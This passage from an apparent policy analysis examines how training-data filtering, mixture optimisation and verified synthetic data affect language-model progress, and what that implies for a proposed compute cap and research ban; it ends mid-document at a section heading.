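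Li and colleagues instead used reference texts to train fastText, a very simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. They gave it about 200,000 documents as good examples and the same number of random web pages as bad ones. The good examples were instructions with answers from the public dataset OpenHermes 2.5 and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Changing only the good examples made a large difference. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, these examples gave a score of 41.0, while Wikipedia articles gave 35.7.

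A more sophisticated classifier seems to matter less than better examples. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether each passage was informative and used the probability of a "yes" as the passage's score. When Li and colleagues tested this method, called Ask-LLM, it scored 28.6, compared with 30.2 for fastText.

Filters also reproduce the preferences of the people who designed their labels. Penedo and colleagues told Llama to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. FineWeb-Edu has more text on history and education than FineWeb, and less on business, entertainment and travel. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on Li and colleagues' labels may mark down news articles simply because they aren't written as questions and answers.

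*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), a method that selects web pages resembling the questions in chosen benchmarks. A model trained on pages selected to match MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scored 53.0 per cent on that test. When the pages were selected to match HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the model scored only 28.7 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Selecting pages that resemble computer code from GitHub produced a model that did worse on general tests than one trained on unfiltered text. A regulator who wanted to restrict "better" filters would therefore have to specify which tasks to judge them on.

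Finally, developers have to choose a cut-off. Li and colleagues' models scored 41.0 when trained on the top 10 per cent of documents, 39.8 on the top 15 per cent and 38.7 on the top 20 per cent. Some developers tighten the cut-off during training. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers required an educational score above 2.75 for one web source at first and above 3.2 in a later stage.

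### Choosing the proportions

Filtering leaves a developer with several sources and the question of how much of each to use. Testing every mixture at full size would cost far too much, so developers train many small models on different mixtures, fit a function from the proportions to the results, and pick the mixture with the best prediction. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the version they used for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their predicted error on task i is

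f_i(p) = c_i + exp(A_i · p)

where p is the list of proportions, and c_i and A_i are constants fitted to the small models' results. (The error is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of the correct answer, so lower is better.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 0.5 for a coding task, and that A is −1 for code and 0 for web text. With 10 per cent code the predicted error is 0.5 + e^(−0.1), or about 1.40. With 40 per cent it falls to 1.17. A reading task might have the opposite signs, so the best mixture is a compromise.

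Chen and colleagues choose the p that minimises

average of f_i(p) + λ × D(p, p₀), subject to p_j ≤ k × N_j / R

D measures how far the mixture departs from p₀, the text's natural proportions. Penalizing this departure helps because the predictions are imperfect, and a moderate penalty (λ = 0.05) gave the best large models. The condition on p_j limits repetition. N_j is the number of tokens available from source j, R is the number of tokens in the whole run, and k is the most times the developer will repeat a source. If code makes up 5 per cent of the available text, the run is as long as all that text, and k is 4, code can't exceed 20 per cent of the mixture.

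The search takes little compute. For 24 topics, Chen and colleagues recommend training at least 75 models of 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each. By the usual rule of thumb, each run takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP and the whole set about 4 × 10^19, which is 0.4 per cent of the draft agreement's Monitored Threshold. Commercial developers use more compute. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes searches with about 60 models of half a billion parameters, each trained on about 60 billion tokens. A search of that size could take around 10^22 FLOP in total, but no single run would come near the threshold. *FastMix* (2026) reports cutting the search time from hundreds of GPU-hours to nearly one.

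A better mixture doesn't always add to the gain from a better filter. Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers to web text. This raised the score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4, an older and more lightly filtered dataset, but lowered it by 1.2 points when it was DCLM-Baseline, their own filtered dataset. Small data improvements may therefore not multiply into a large gain, as they would if they were independent.

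### Experiments that change only the data

Many comparisons between datasets are unreliable because the models also differ in design or training. The experiments in the table kept the training recipe fixed.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Change in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 350 billion | FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu | MMLU from 33 to 37 per cent; ARC, a science test, from 46 to 57 |
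| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | 140 billion | FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline | 22-task score from 38.7 to 44.1 |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | 0.8 billion | 524 billion | All of C4 to the part Ask-LLM selected | Equal to a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on all of C4 |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | Lightly cleaned web text to DCLM-Baseline, then to BETR | 10-task average from 63.3 to 64.8, then to 66.5 |
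| Chen and colleagues | 1 billion | 100 billion | Natural proportions to an optimised mixture | About 12 per cent better; same result in a third of the training steps |

In newer work, further filtering improved results even on text that had already been filtered well. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied another filter to DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Compared with random selection from the same dataset, this raised the average score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 2.5 points on DCLM-Baseline and 2.2 points on FineWeb-Edu. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens and found a significant improvement over random selection on eight common tests.

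### A compute multiplier from published figures

Penedo and colleagues report that a model with 1.71 billion parameters reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. With Matrix, the next best public dataset on that test, the same model needed about 300 billion tokens. The training compute is

- FineWeb-Edu: 6 × (1.71 × 10^9) × (3.8 × 10^10) ≈ 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP
- Matrix: 6 × (1.71 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

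so the multiplier is about 7.9.

This leaves out the compute used to run the classifier. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. Producing 38 billion tokens would take about 175 of those hours, or roughly 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP at the speed of Li and colleagues' training runs. Including this compute lowers the multiplier to just under 5. A compute cap would probably exclude both this compute and the compute a teacher model uses to generate answers.

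7.9 is still too high as a general estimate, because a score of 33.6 per cent is not much better than guessing and the filter favours the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests. The BETR study gives a broader estimate, based on more than 500 models trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Its multiplier was 4.7 over text without a quality filter, and 1.8 to 2.8 over the best older filters. The multiplier over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8 on a test of language understanding to 10.4 on a test of school science.

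Developers already filter their data, so they mostly have the 4.7 multiplier already, and a ban on new research could only prevent the next improvement. With a multiplier of 1.8 to 2.8, that improvement would be a good find but not a rare one on Amodei's scale, and part of the gain came from aiming the filter at the tests. With a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the filter aimed at ten benchmarks beat DCLM-Baseline by 1.7 points on those ten but lost to it by 2.1 points on 39 others. A filter aimed at the 39 did only slightly better than DCLM-Baseline on the ten. The gain in general ability therefore looks much smaller than the headline multiplier.

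### Why the best cut-off depends on compute

Strict filtering leaves less text to train on. If a developer keeps the best tenth of a pool of 10 trillion tokens, a training run of 10 trillion tokens must go through the remaining 1 trillion ten times. A model learns less from each repeat. A looser cut-off lowers the average quality of the text but gives the model more new text to learn from.

Some repetition of training data does little harm. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found almost no loss from up to four passes. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text could beat a single pass over a pool ten times larger, if the developer adjusted the training recipe. Sachdeva and colleagues trained a model on a tenth of C4, a dataset of 184 billion tokens, repeating that tenth some 28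 times, and it still beat a model trained on all of C4.

Repetition would hardly be a problem at the Strict Threshold. The run of 5.5 trillion tokens described earlier would take about one and a half passes through DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, or just over four passes through FineWeb-Edu.

Larger training runs seem to favour looser filters even without repetition, perhaps because large models can learn from noisier text. From its experiments, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* derives a formula for the best percentage of text to keep:

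F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is the training compute in FLOP. This gives 4 per cent at 10^20 FLOP, 13 per cent at 10^22 and 40 per cent at 10^24, though the last figure lies well beyond the runs behind the formula. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) looked for the same trend with another kind of classifier and found no clear one.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether filtering would eventually become useless. They applied each of five common filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, then trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version until the models stopped improving or the budget ran out. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the filtered versions, and showed no sign of catching up. Models with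 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Given enough training, even extra pages with the words in random order helped the larger models.

They then estimated that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would start to outperform filtered text at around 10^30 FLOP, a million times the Strict Threshold. They also wrote that filtering should stay important when compute is scarce. A compute cap would impose that scarcity by law, so it would keep developers in the range where good filters are most useful.

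### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Most of this research relies on small models, and their rankings of datasets hold up fairly well for large models. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data and found that results at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those at about 400 million, 0.96 with those at 1.4 billion and 0.98 with those at 2.8 billion. For mixtures, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.9 between models of 30 million and 1 billion parameters, but only 0.73 when the small models had 1 million. *DataDecide* (2025) tested eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes to choose between datasets, and none did better for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size.

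The evidence is weaker for difficult skills. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small models' benchmark scores are noisy or no better than chance. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) finds that tiny models become unreliable guides when the goals include harder mathematics and code, which are probably the skills most relevant to a halt. A survey, *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), says that two well-known mixture methods are not guaranteed to work beyond the model sizes and data their developers sampled.

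Small experiments are also a poor guide to how strict a filter should be. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best as compute increased. A developer can probably use small models to compare two filters that keep the same amount of text, but would have to adjust the cut-off for the full run.

Even useful experiments are easy to hide. Li and colleagues' smallest standard run takes 26 hours on one H100, so a 16-chip cluster, which the November draft leaves unmonitored, could finish it in under two hours.

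### One classifier, many uses

Almost none of the software in these pipelines is specific to AI development. FastText sorts text into any categories a user gives it. Li and colleagues used it to find good training text, and Penedo and colleagues used it to identify English. The same code becomes a spam filter when trained on emails that people have marked as junk. MinHash dates from 1997. The extraction tool Li and colleagues chose comes from the developers of ChatNoir, an academic search engine. Li and colleagues also tried PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance, as a quality filter, but it made their models slightly worse. Mixture optimisation isn't specific to AI either. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) shows that it closely matches the mixture experiment, a classical statistical design in which researchers vary the proportions of ingredients in a blend.

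A ban on the code would therefore affect search companies and email providers, and it would achieve little because the code is already widely available. The labels are a better target, because they turn a general classifier into a filter for training data. But the instructions for producing them can fit on a sheet of paper. Most of the difference between FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb comes from one prompt and a cut-off of 3.

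A regulator could instead look at how developers test their filters. An email provider checks a spam filter against messages that users have marked, whereas developers of training data check a filter by training language models on each version of the data and comparing the models' scores. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models this way, and Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments. A rule restricting these comparisons would not affect search engines or spam filters, but it would cover safety experiments such as those of O'Brien and colleagues, which would need an exemption. It also would not stop a developer from applying a published filter without testing it.

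## How much of AI progress has come from better data

Results for single filters and mixtures don't show how much of the overall improvement in language models has come from data. That share determines what governments could achieve by banning research on architectures and training algorithms while still allowing data work. If data has contributed little, such a ban could prevent most of the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If data has contributed most of the gains, the compute needed would keep falling almost as before.

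### Old and new recipes on old and new text

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Millidge compared Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's newer Qwen3, which is far more capable despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests developers use. Qwen3 also had more training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge admitted to arguing from experience without detailed evidence, and suggested a better test would be to train old and new model recipes on old and new datasets with the same compute.

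Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often covers AI, and Jerry Han published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and similar choices) and a public training corpus. The 2019 recipe came from GPT-2, and the 2025 recipe came from Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

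Patel and Han trained a model with each of the 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven corpora, using 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP per combination. They also made repeated runs at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP to see how scores rose with compute, trying several model sizes at each budget to find the best split of compute between parameters and text. Prediction loss is hard to compare between models trained on different corpora, so they used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They used the scores to calculate a compute multiplier for each newer recipe and corpus.

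| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Yearly factor (error range) |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 12.0-fold | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Recipe only | 3.7-fold | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both together | About 15-fold | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

The gain from data was more than three times the gain from recipes. Patel and Han also found that the two gains were mostly independent. A sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explains 88 per cent of the variance in the 49 scores. The other 12 per cent comes from noise and from pairings of recipe and corpus that work unusually well or badly together. A developer with a frozen recipe could therefore still have benefited from most of the later improvements in data, which would weaken a ban limited to model methods.

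Measured in compute, however, the gains from recipe and corpus overlap considerably. If they were independent, changing both would have multiplied efficiency by 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44, but the joint gain was only a third of that. On these figures, a developer who adopted every new corpus but kept GPT-2's recipe would have improved efficiency 1.51-fold a year, compared with 1.57-fold for one who improved both. The error ranges of those two rates overlap, so the experiment can't show how much a ban on new recipes would have slowed progress, but it suggests the effect would have been small.

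### The limits of a small experiment

In their largest runs, Patel and Han used a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the November draft's Strict Threshold allows. They warn that better data may matter less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to learn from almost anything. Mohri and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. In their simplified model, a network with enough capacity can fit both useful and useless tasks, whereas a smaller one does worse on some tasks because it has to fit the others.

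Small runs also understate the value of better recipes. Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by keeping training stable and memory use manageable as models and clusters grew, which made very large runs possible. That benefit barely shows at 10^19 FLOP, and it would be worth less under a compute cap because developers could not attempt larger runs.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a corpus with 22 curated sources that include scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such text helps little with the questions in OLMES, which are in ordinary English prose. A programming test might have reversed the order. Patel and Han also expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than the error ranges, because they tuned little apart from the learning rate.

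Finally, the experiment covers only pre-training, and most of its corpora come from one web archive, Common Crawl. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, text that experts write for AI companies, or the training environments described earlier. They note that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which these environments support. Their figures therefore measure how well people have learned to select web text, which is only part of what data companies and AI developers now do.

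### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, appears to leave much less room for data. Its current version accounts for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer contributes 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and amount of text contributes 3.7-fold. These are the two changes behind the 88 per cent share mentioned earlier. (MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, gave 91 per cent in a summary of an earlier version, which extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2025.)

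The transformer's share is so large because its advantage grows with compute. Gundlach's team trained small models of both kinds and fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, C is the training compute, and A is a constant. The exponent α came out at 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer therefore needs compute that grows only as C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. Its advantage grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and far larger by 2023, although nobody had to invent anything in between.

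These extrapolations are very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. With the result at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, changing that gap by 25 per cent moves the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Gundlach's team did not vary the training data, but estimated from other studies that better datasets contributed at most a 3-fold gain, a figure they called highly uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold total gain for roughly the same period, 6.5 times the Gundlach team's total, and better data could explain some of the difference.

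The two experiments are more compatible than they look, because Patel and Han's comparison excludes the two large gains that Gundlach's team found, from adopting the transformer and from better balancing model size with the amount of training text. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and Patel and Han gave every model its best balance. Without those two changes, Gundlach's team attributes only a 2.6-fold gain to model methods, not far from Patel and Han's 3.7.

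*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this work to policy. It uses the earlier version's figures to estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months along the path developers actually took. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, it would have halved only about every 13 months, and most of that progress came from the single switch to transformers. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than MIRI assumed, which reduces the need to ban research. That seems right for architectures, but the estimates are less reassuring about data because they measure loss, which misses much of the value of better data.

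### Why older estimates called data gains "algorithmic"

The rate Ho and colleagues estimated includes gains from better text, because their equation attributes any improvement not explained by model size or amount of text to the year of publication. If a 2023 model trained on filtered text predicts better than a 2019 model of the same size trained on the same amount of raw web text, the equation treats the difference like a gain from a better architecture.

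The fitted equation contains a hint that data was important. It attributes 16.8 per cent of the improvement between a 2012 neural network and GPT-3 to more efficient use of data, and only 2.1 per cent to more efficient use of parameters. Better text would produce this pattern, but so would an algorithm that learned more from the same text. Anson Ho, who led the study, has since called this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse the result.

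An estimate that includes data gains in principle can still miss most of them. Ho and colleagues scored models on how well they predicted Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that better training data helps only slightly with such predictions but can help a lot on tests of knowledge and reasoning. If so, some of the gains from data come on top of the threefold yearly fall that MIRI assumes. This may be one reason why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses test scores, gives a higher rate, sixfold a year.

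### Byrnes's breakdown and its critics

Byrnes estimated that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and the correction to model size, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Byrnes separately counted gains from data and from software that makes fuller use of particular chips. The software gains are limited because no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity.

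As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a fall of roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggested that 6-fold of this might come from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software fitted to the hardware, and 8-fold from data. GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, whereas nanochat learns from FineWeb-Edu. The total cost reduction is well founded, but the breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes admits having no experience training language models.

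Several readers thought Byrnes gave algorithms too little credit. One pointed out that Gundlach's team had tested only six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, including an optimizer called Muon that roughly doubles efficiency by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that Muon and several others fell outside the period they studied, which ends in mid-2023. Byrnes had first estimated the gain from learning algorithms at 3- to 5-fold, and he raised it to 10-fold after such comments.

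The same reader cited Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, which matched the common-sense test scores of two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute and without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text from books, so the example could equally support the case for data.

Another reader questioned whether anyone can separate data from algorithms. Better algorithms produce better synthetic data, and problems with checkable answers became much more useful once researchers learned how to apply reinforcement learning to them. This is a serious difficulty for a ban that covers only model methods, because officials would have to decide whether a new way of generating training problems is a method or a dataset.

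Taking logarithms makes the three breakdowns comparable, because it turns multipliers into quantities that add up. Byrnes's figure excludes hardware and hardware-specific software.

| Source | Period | Measure | Gain from data | Data's share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 | Ten easy tests | 12-fold | 66 per cent |
| Byrnes | 2019 to 2026 | Reasoning and knowledge tests | 8-fold (a guess) | 56 per cent |
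| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012 to 2023 | Loss | Up to 6.5-fold, if data explains the whole gap | Up to 19 per cent |

Better data accounts for a large share of AI progress when researchers measure progress by test performance and start after the transformer, and a small share when they measure it by loss and start before the transformer. The later starting point and the tests are more relevant to a halt that begins now, though the tests in these studies are far easier than the tasks that worry MIRI.

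Ho (2026), writing for Epoch AI, judged that data and scale both matter but that neither explanation fits all the evidence. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Ho's preferred rate of tenfold a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient in that time, which is hard to believe when the two architectures are fairly similar. Better data could explain much of the gain. It is also consistent with models improving during 2025 without much growth in training compute. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so Ho hesitates to attribute most of it to data.

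### If only data kept improving

Suppose a ban stopped all progress in model methods, and data kept improving at Patel and Han's rate of 1.51-fold a year. A capability that costs 10^24 FLOP at the start would cost

10^24 / 1.51^10 ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

after ten years. The table compares this with other cases.

| What keeps improving | Yearly factor | Cost after ten years (FLOP) | Years until the cost falls to 10^22 FLOP |
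|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipes only | 1.24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 21 |
| Data only | 1.51 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 11 |
| Both, at the joint rate | 1.57 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 10 |
| Everything, at MIRI's assumed rate | 3 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 4 |

If only data improved, the Strict Threshold would lose its margin over the Monitored Threshold in about eleven years, instead of the four that MIRI's figures suggest. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in a little under seven years, instead of two and a half. Most of the extra time this would give governments comes from using Patel and Han's slower overall rate. Within their figures, banning new recipes delays the loss of the margin by only about a year, whereas banning data work delays it by about eleven.

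The data-only rate could be too high, because the easiest gains may already have been made. Common Crawl contains a limited amount of good text, and less of it remains for each new filter to find. Suppose, as an illustration, that the yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, shrinks by a tenth each year. The compute needed would then fall about 15-fold in ten years, to 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP. It could never fall more than 62-fold in total, so it would stay above the Monitored Threshold indefinitely.

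Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect diminishing returns. So far, developers have improved data mostly by extracting the best of what people already know or have made. Once data matches the work of top experts, developers have to construct anything better, which takes more effort and compute. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, since reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data in some areas. It also concedes that data in many fields has been approaching expert quality, possibly without any slowdown yet. If so, the effect may be small.

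Weaker effects in large models are another reason to lower the estimate. If larger runs do favour looser filters, a developer near the cap would discard less text, so it might gain less from ranking text better. But in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the shift towards looser filters was much more gradual when models of a fixed size were trained on more text. Developers often train small models for a long time to make them cheap to run, and strict filters would probably stay useful for these models.

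There are also good reasons to think the rate is too low. AI companies spend billions of dollars on expert data and training environments, and Byrnes argues that they would hardly do so unless it improved their best models. Patel and Han didn't measure the effect of either. If the kinds of data they left out contributed as much as better web text, the yearly factor would be 1.51², or about 2.3. The compute required would then reach 10^22 FLOP in less than six years. A ban on new methods would not prevent this, because developers could keep building environments for the reinforcement learning techniques they already have.

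Automation could raise the rate further. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that much of the past progress in data came from training models on different datasets and comparing the results, which AI systems could do. Such experiments need little compute, so a cap on individual training runs would barely restrict them.

A rate of 1.51 is probably too high to assume for web filtering alone over a decade, but it looks more likely to be too low for data work as a whole, at least for the first few years.

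### An experiment that would settle it

Patel and Han's design would be much more informative at larger scale. Researchers could train each combination of three recipes and three datasets three times at each of 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP to see whether the multiplier for data shrinks as compute grows. The 81 runs would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of one run at the Strict Threshold, though tuning each combination would add to this. At least one dataset should include synthetic and expert-written text, and each model should go through post-training. The tests should cover difficult mathematics, programming and long tasks, and should be written after the datasets are complete so that nobody can select data to match the questions.

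Even this would measure only past progress. To estimate how much progress would continue under a ban on new model methods, a developer could give three teams the same starting model recipe, the same starting data and the same compute for a year. One team could change only the data, another only the recipe, and the third both. If the data team got nearly as far as the unrestricted team, a ban limited to model methods would do little to slow progress. The developer would first have to decide whether a new way of generating synthetic data counts as a change to the data or to the recipe, and regulators would have to decide the same thing.

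## When synthetic data lets a model exceed the model that taught it

The line between data and method is especially hard to draw for synthetic data, because some ways of generating it do more than copy an existing model. A frontier rule, which restricts only work that helps raise the highest capability reached, exempts ordinary distillation on the assumption that students stay at or below their teachers' level. That assumption roughly holds when the student only imitates the teacher, but it fails when developers check the teacher's answers and train the student only on those that pass.

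### Why plain imitation has a ceiling

A student model that imitated its teacher perfectly would also copy its mistakes. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, 90 per cent of the answers the student learns from are wrong, and a perfect imitator would also succeed 10 per cent of the time. Training on more of these answers brings the student closer to the teacher's performance but not past it.

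Repeatedly training models on unchecked model output can make them worse, an effect that Shumailov and colleagues made known as "model collapse" in papers from 2023 and 2024. One cause is sampling. If one document in a thousand mentions a rare subject, a sample of 1,000 generated documents has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on a sample without the subject can't pass it on to its successor. In one experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's.

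Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, replied that many prominent papers on collapse assume developers delete all earlier data after each round. In practice, developers add synthetic text to a growing stock of human text. They also found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, which helps explain why researchers disagreed about the same results. For example, an image generator's error doubled over five rounds and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse, while another saw evidence that keeping the old data prevents collapse. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) likewise describes keeping some human data as a simple remedy.

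Schaeffer and colleagues still take the loss of rare material seriously. But a plan for a halt can't rely on model collapse to stop progress, because developers can avoid the worst of it by keeping their old data.

### What a verifier adds

Suppose that a teacher has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set, and that its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct answer in 20 attempts is

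1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

With 1,000 such problems, the teacher makes 20,000 attempts and gets about 2,000 right, solving about 880 of the problems at least once. A proof checker picks out the correct attempts, and the student trains on those alone. Because every example it sees is correct, the student can learn to do better than the teacher's average success rate of 10%. The improved student can then generate answers for another round. Researchers call this cycle expert iteration.

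The new information comes from the verifier, because models are often bad at identifying their own best answers. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. Its first-choice answer was accurate to within 1 per cent in 20 per cent of cases. When the model produced 50 candidates and a checker picked the most accurate, that share rose to 60 per cent. Selecting the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 19 per cent.

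The 88 per cent figure depends on the teacher being equally likely to solve every problem. A teacher that always solves 100 of the 1,000 problems and never solves the other 900 also averages 10 per cent, but checking its answers would teach the student nothing new. Much of the disagreement about verified data is over which case is closer to the truth.

Verifiers also make mistakes. If one accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

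(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

When the teacher solves problems half the time, 95 per cent of the answers that the same verifier accepts are correct, but this falls to 16 per cent when the teacher solves them once in a hundred attempts. A fixed error rate therefore does the most damage on the hardest problems, where a developer trying to pass the frontier most needs good data. If the teacher succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the verifier can accept only about one in every 180 wrong answers if the resulting set is to be 95 per cent correct.

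A student may not need a set that clean. Feng and colleagues analysed a simplified case with two possible labels and unlimited data. They proved that the student becomes perfectly accurate if the teacher's error rate is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

where φ is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct label and ψ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. This amounts to requiring that more than half of the accepted labels are right. For the verifier above, p* is 0.95, so a teacher that is wrong 90 per cent of the time is good enough, even though a third of the accepted labels are wrong. With a teacher that is wrong 99 per cent of the time, the student learns the opposite of the truth. Real problems have more than two possible answers and real data is limited, so the change would be less abrupt, but the result does suggest that students tolerate a fair amount of error.

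Making a verifier stricter can increase the retrained model's error. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studied a model that fits a straight-line relationship to data, generates new data from its own fit with some random noise, and retrains on the points a perfect verifier accepts. A stricter verifier leaves fewer points, and they can be unrepresentative because it tends to accept cases the model already handles well. When retraining updated only some of the model's parameters, error first fell and then rose as the verifier got stricter. When retraining updated all of them and the verifier was strict enough relative to the noise, each round shrank what remained of the original error by a roughly constant factor.

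That describes well how a model could improve itself, but it assumes a verifier that measures every error exactly. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a study of a similar model, found that the benefit also depends on the verifier's bias. In mathematics experiments with language models, *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that repeated rounds with the same amount of filtered data improved a model at first and then made it worse. Increasing the amount each round mostly avoided the decline.

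### Voting, search and several teachers

A developer without a verifier can average out a teacher's random errors by asking the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. If a teacher answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 15 independent answers is right 79 per cent of the time. If the teacher is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 21 per cent of the time, so voting also makes systematic errors more common.

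Search gives the teacher more time than the student will have. Some theorem provers try many next steps and check each one, while others use the checker's error messages to repair their proofs. The prover in *Compile to Compress* (2026) revises a failed proof until it passes or the budget runs out, and the successful repairs become training data. The student then learns to produce, with little search, proofs that took the teacher many attempts.

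A student trained on several teachers can be better overall than any of them. Suppose one teacher solves 60 per cent of coding problems and 30 per cent of mathematics problems, and another does the reverse. A student that imitates the better teacher in each subject could approach 60 per cent in both, while each teacher averages 45. But without a verifier, it would not beat the better teacher in either subject.

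### Students that beat their teachers

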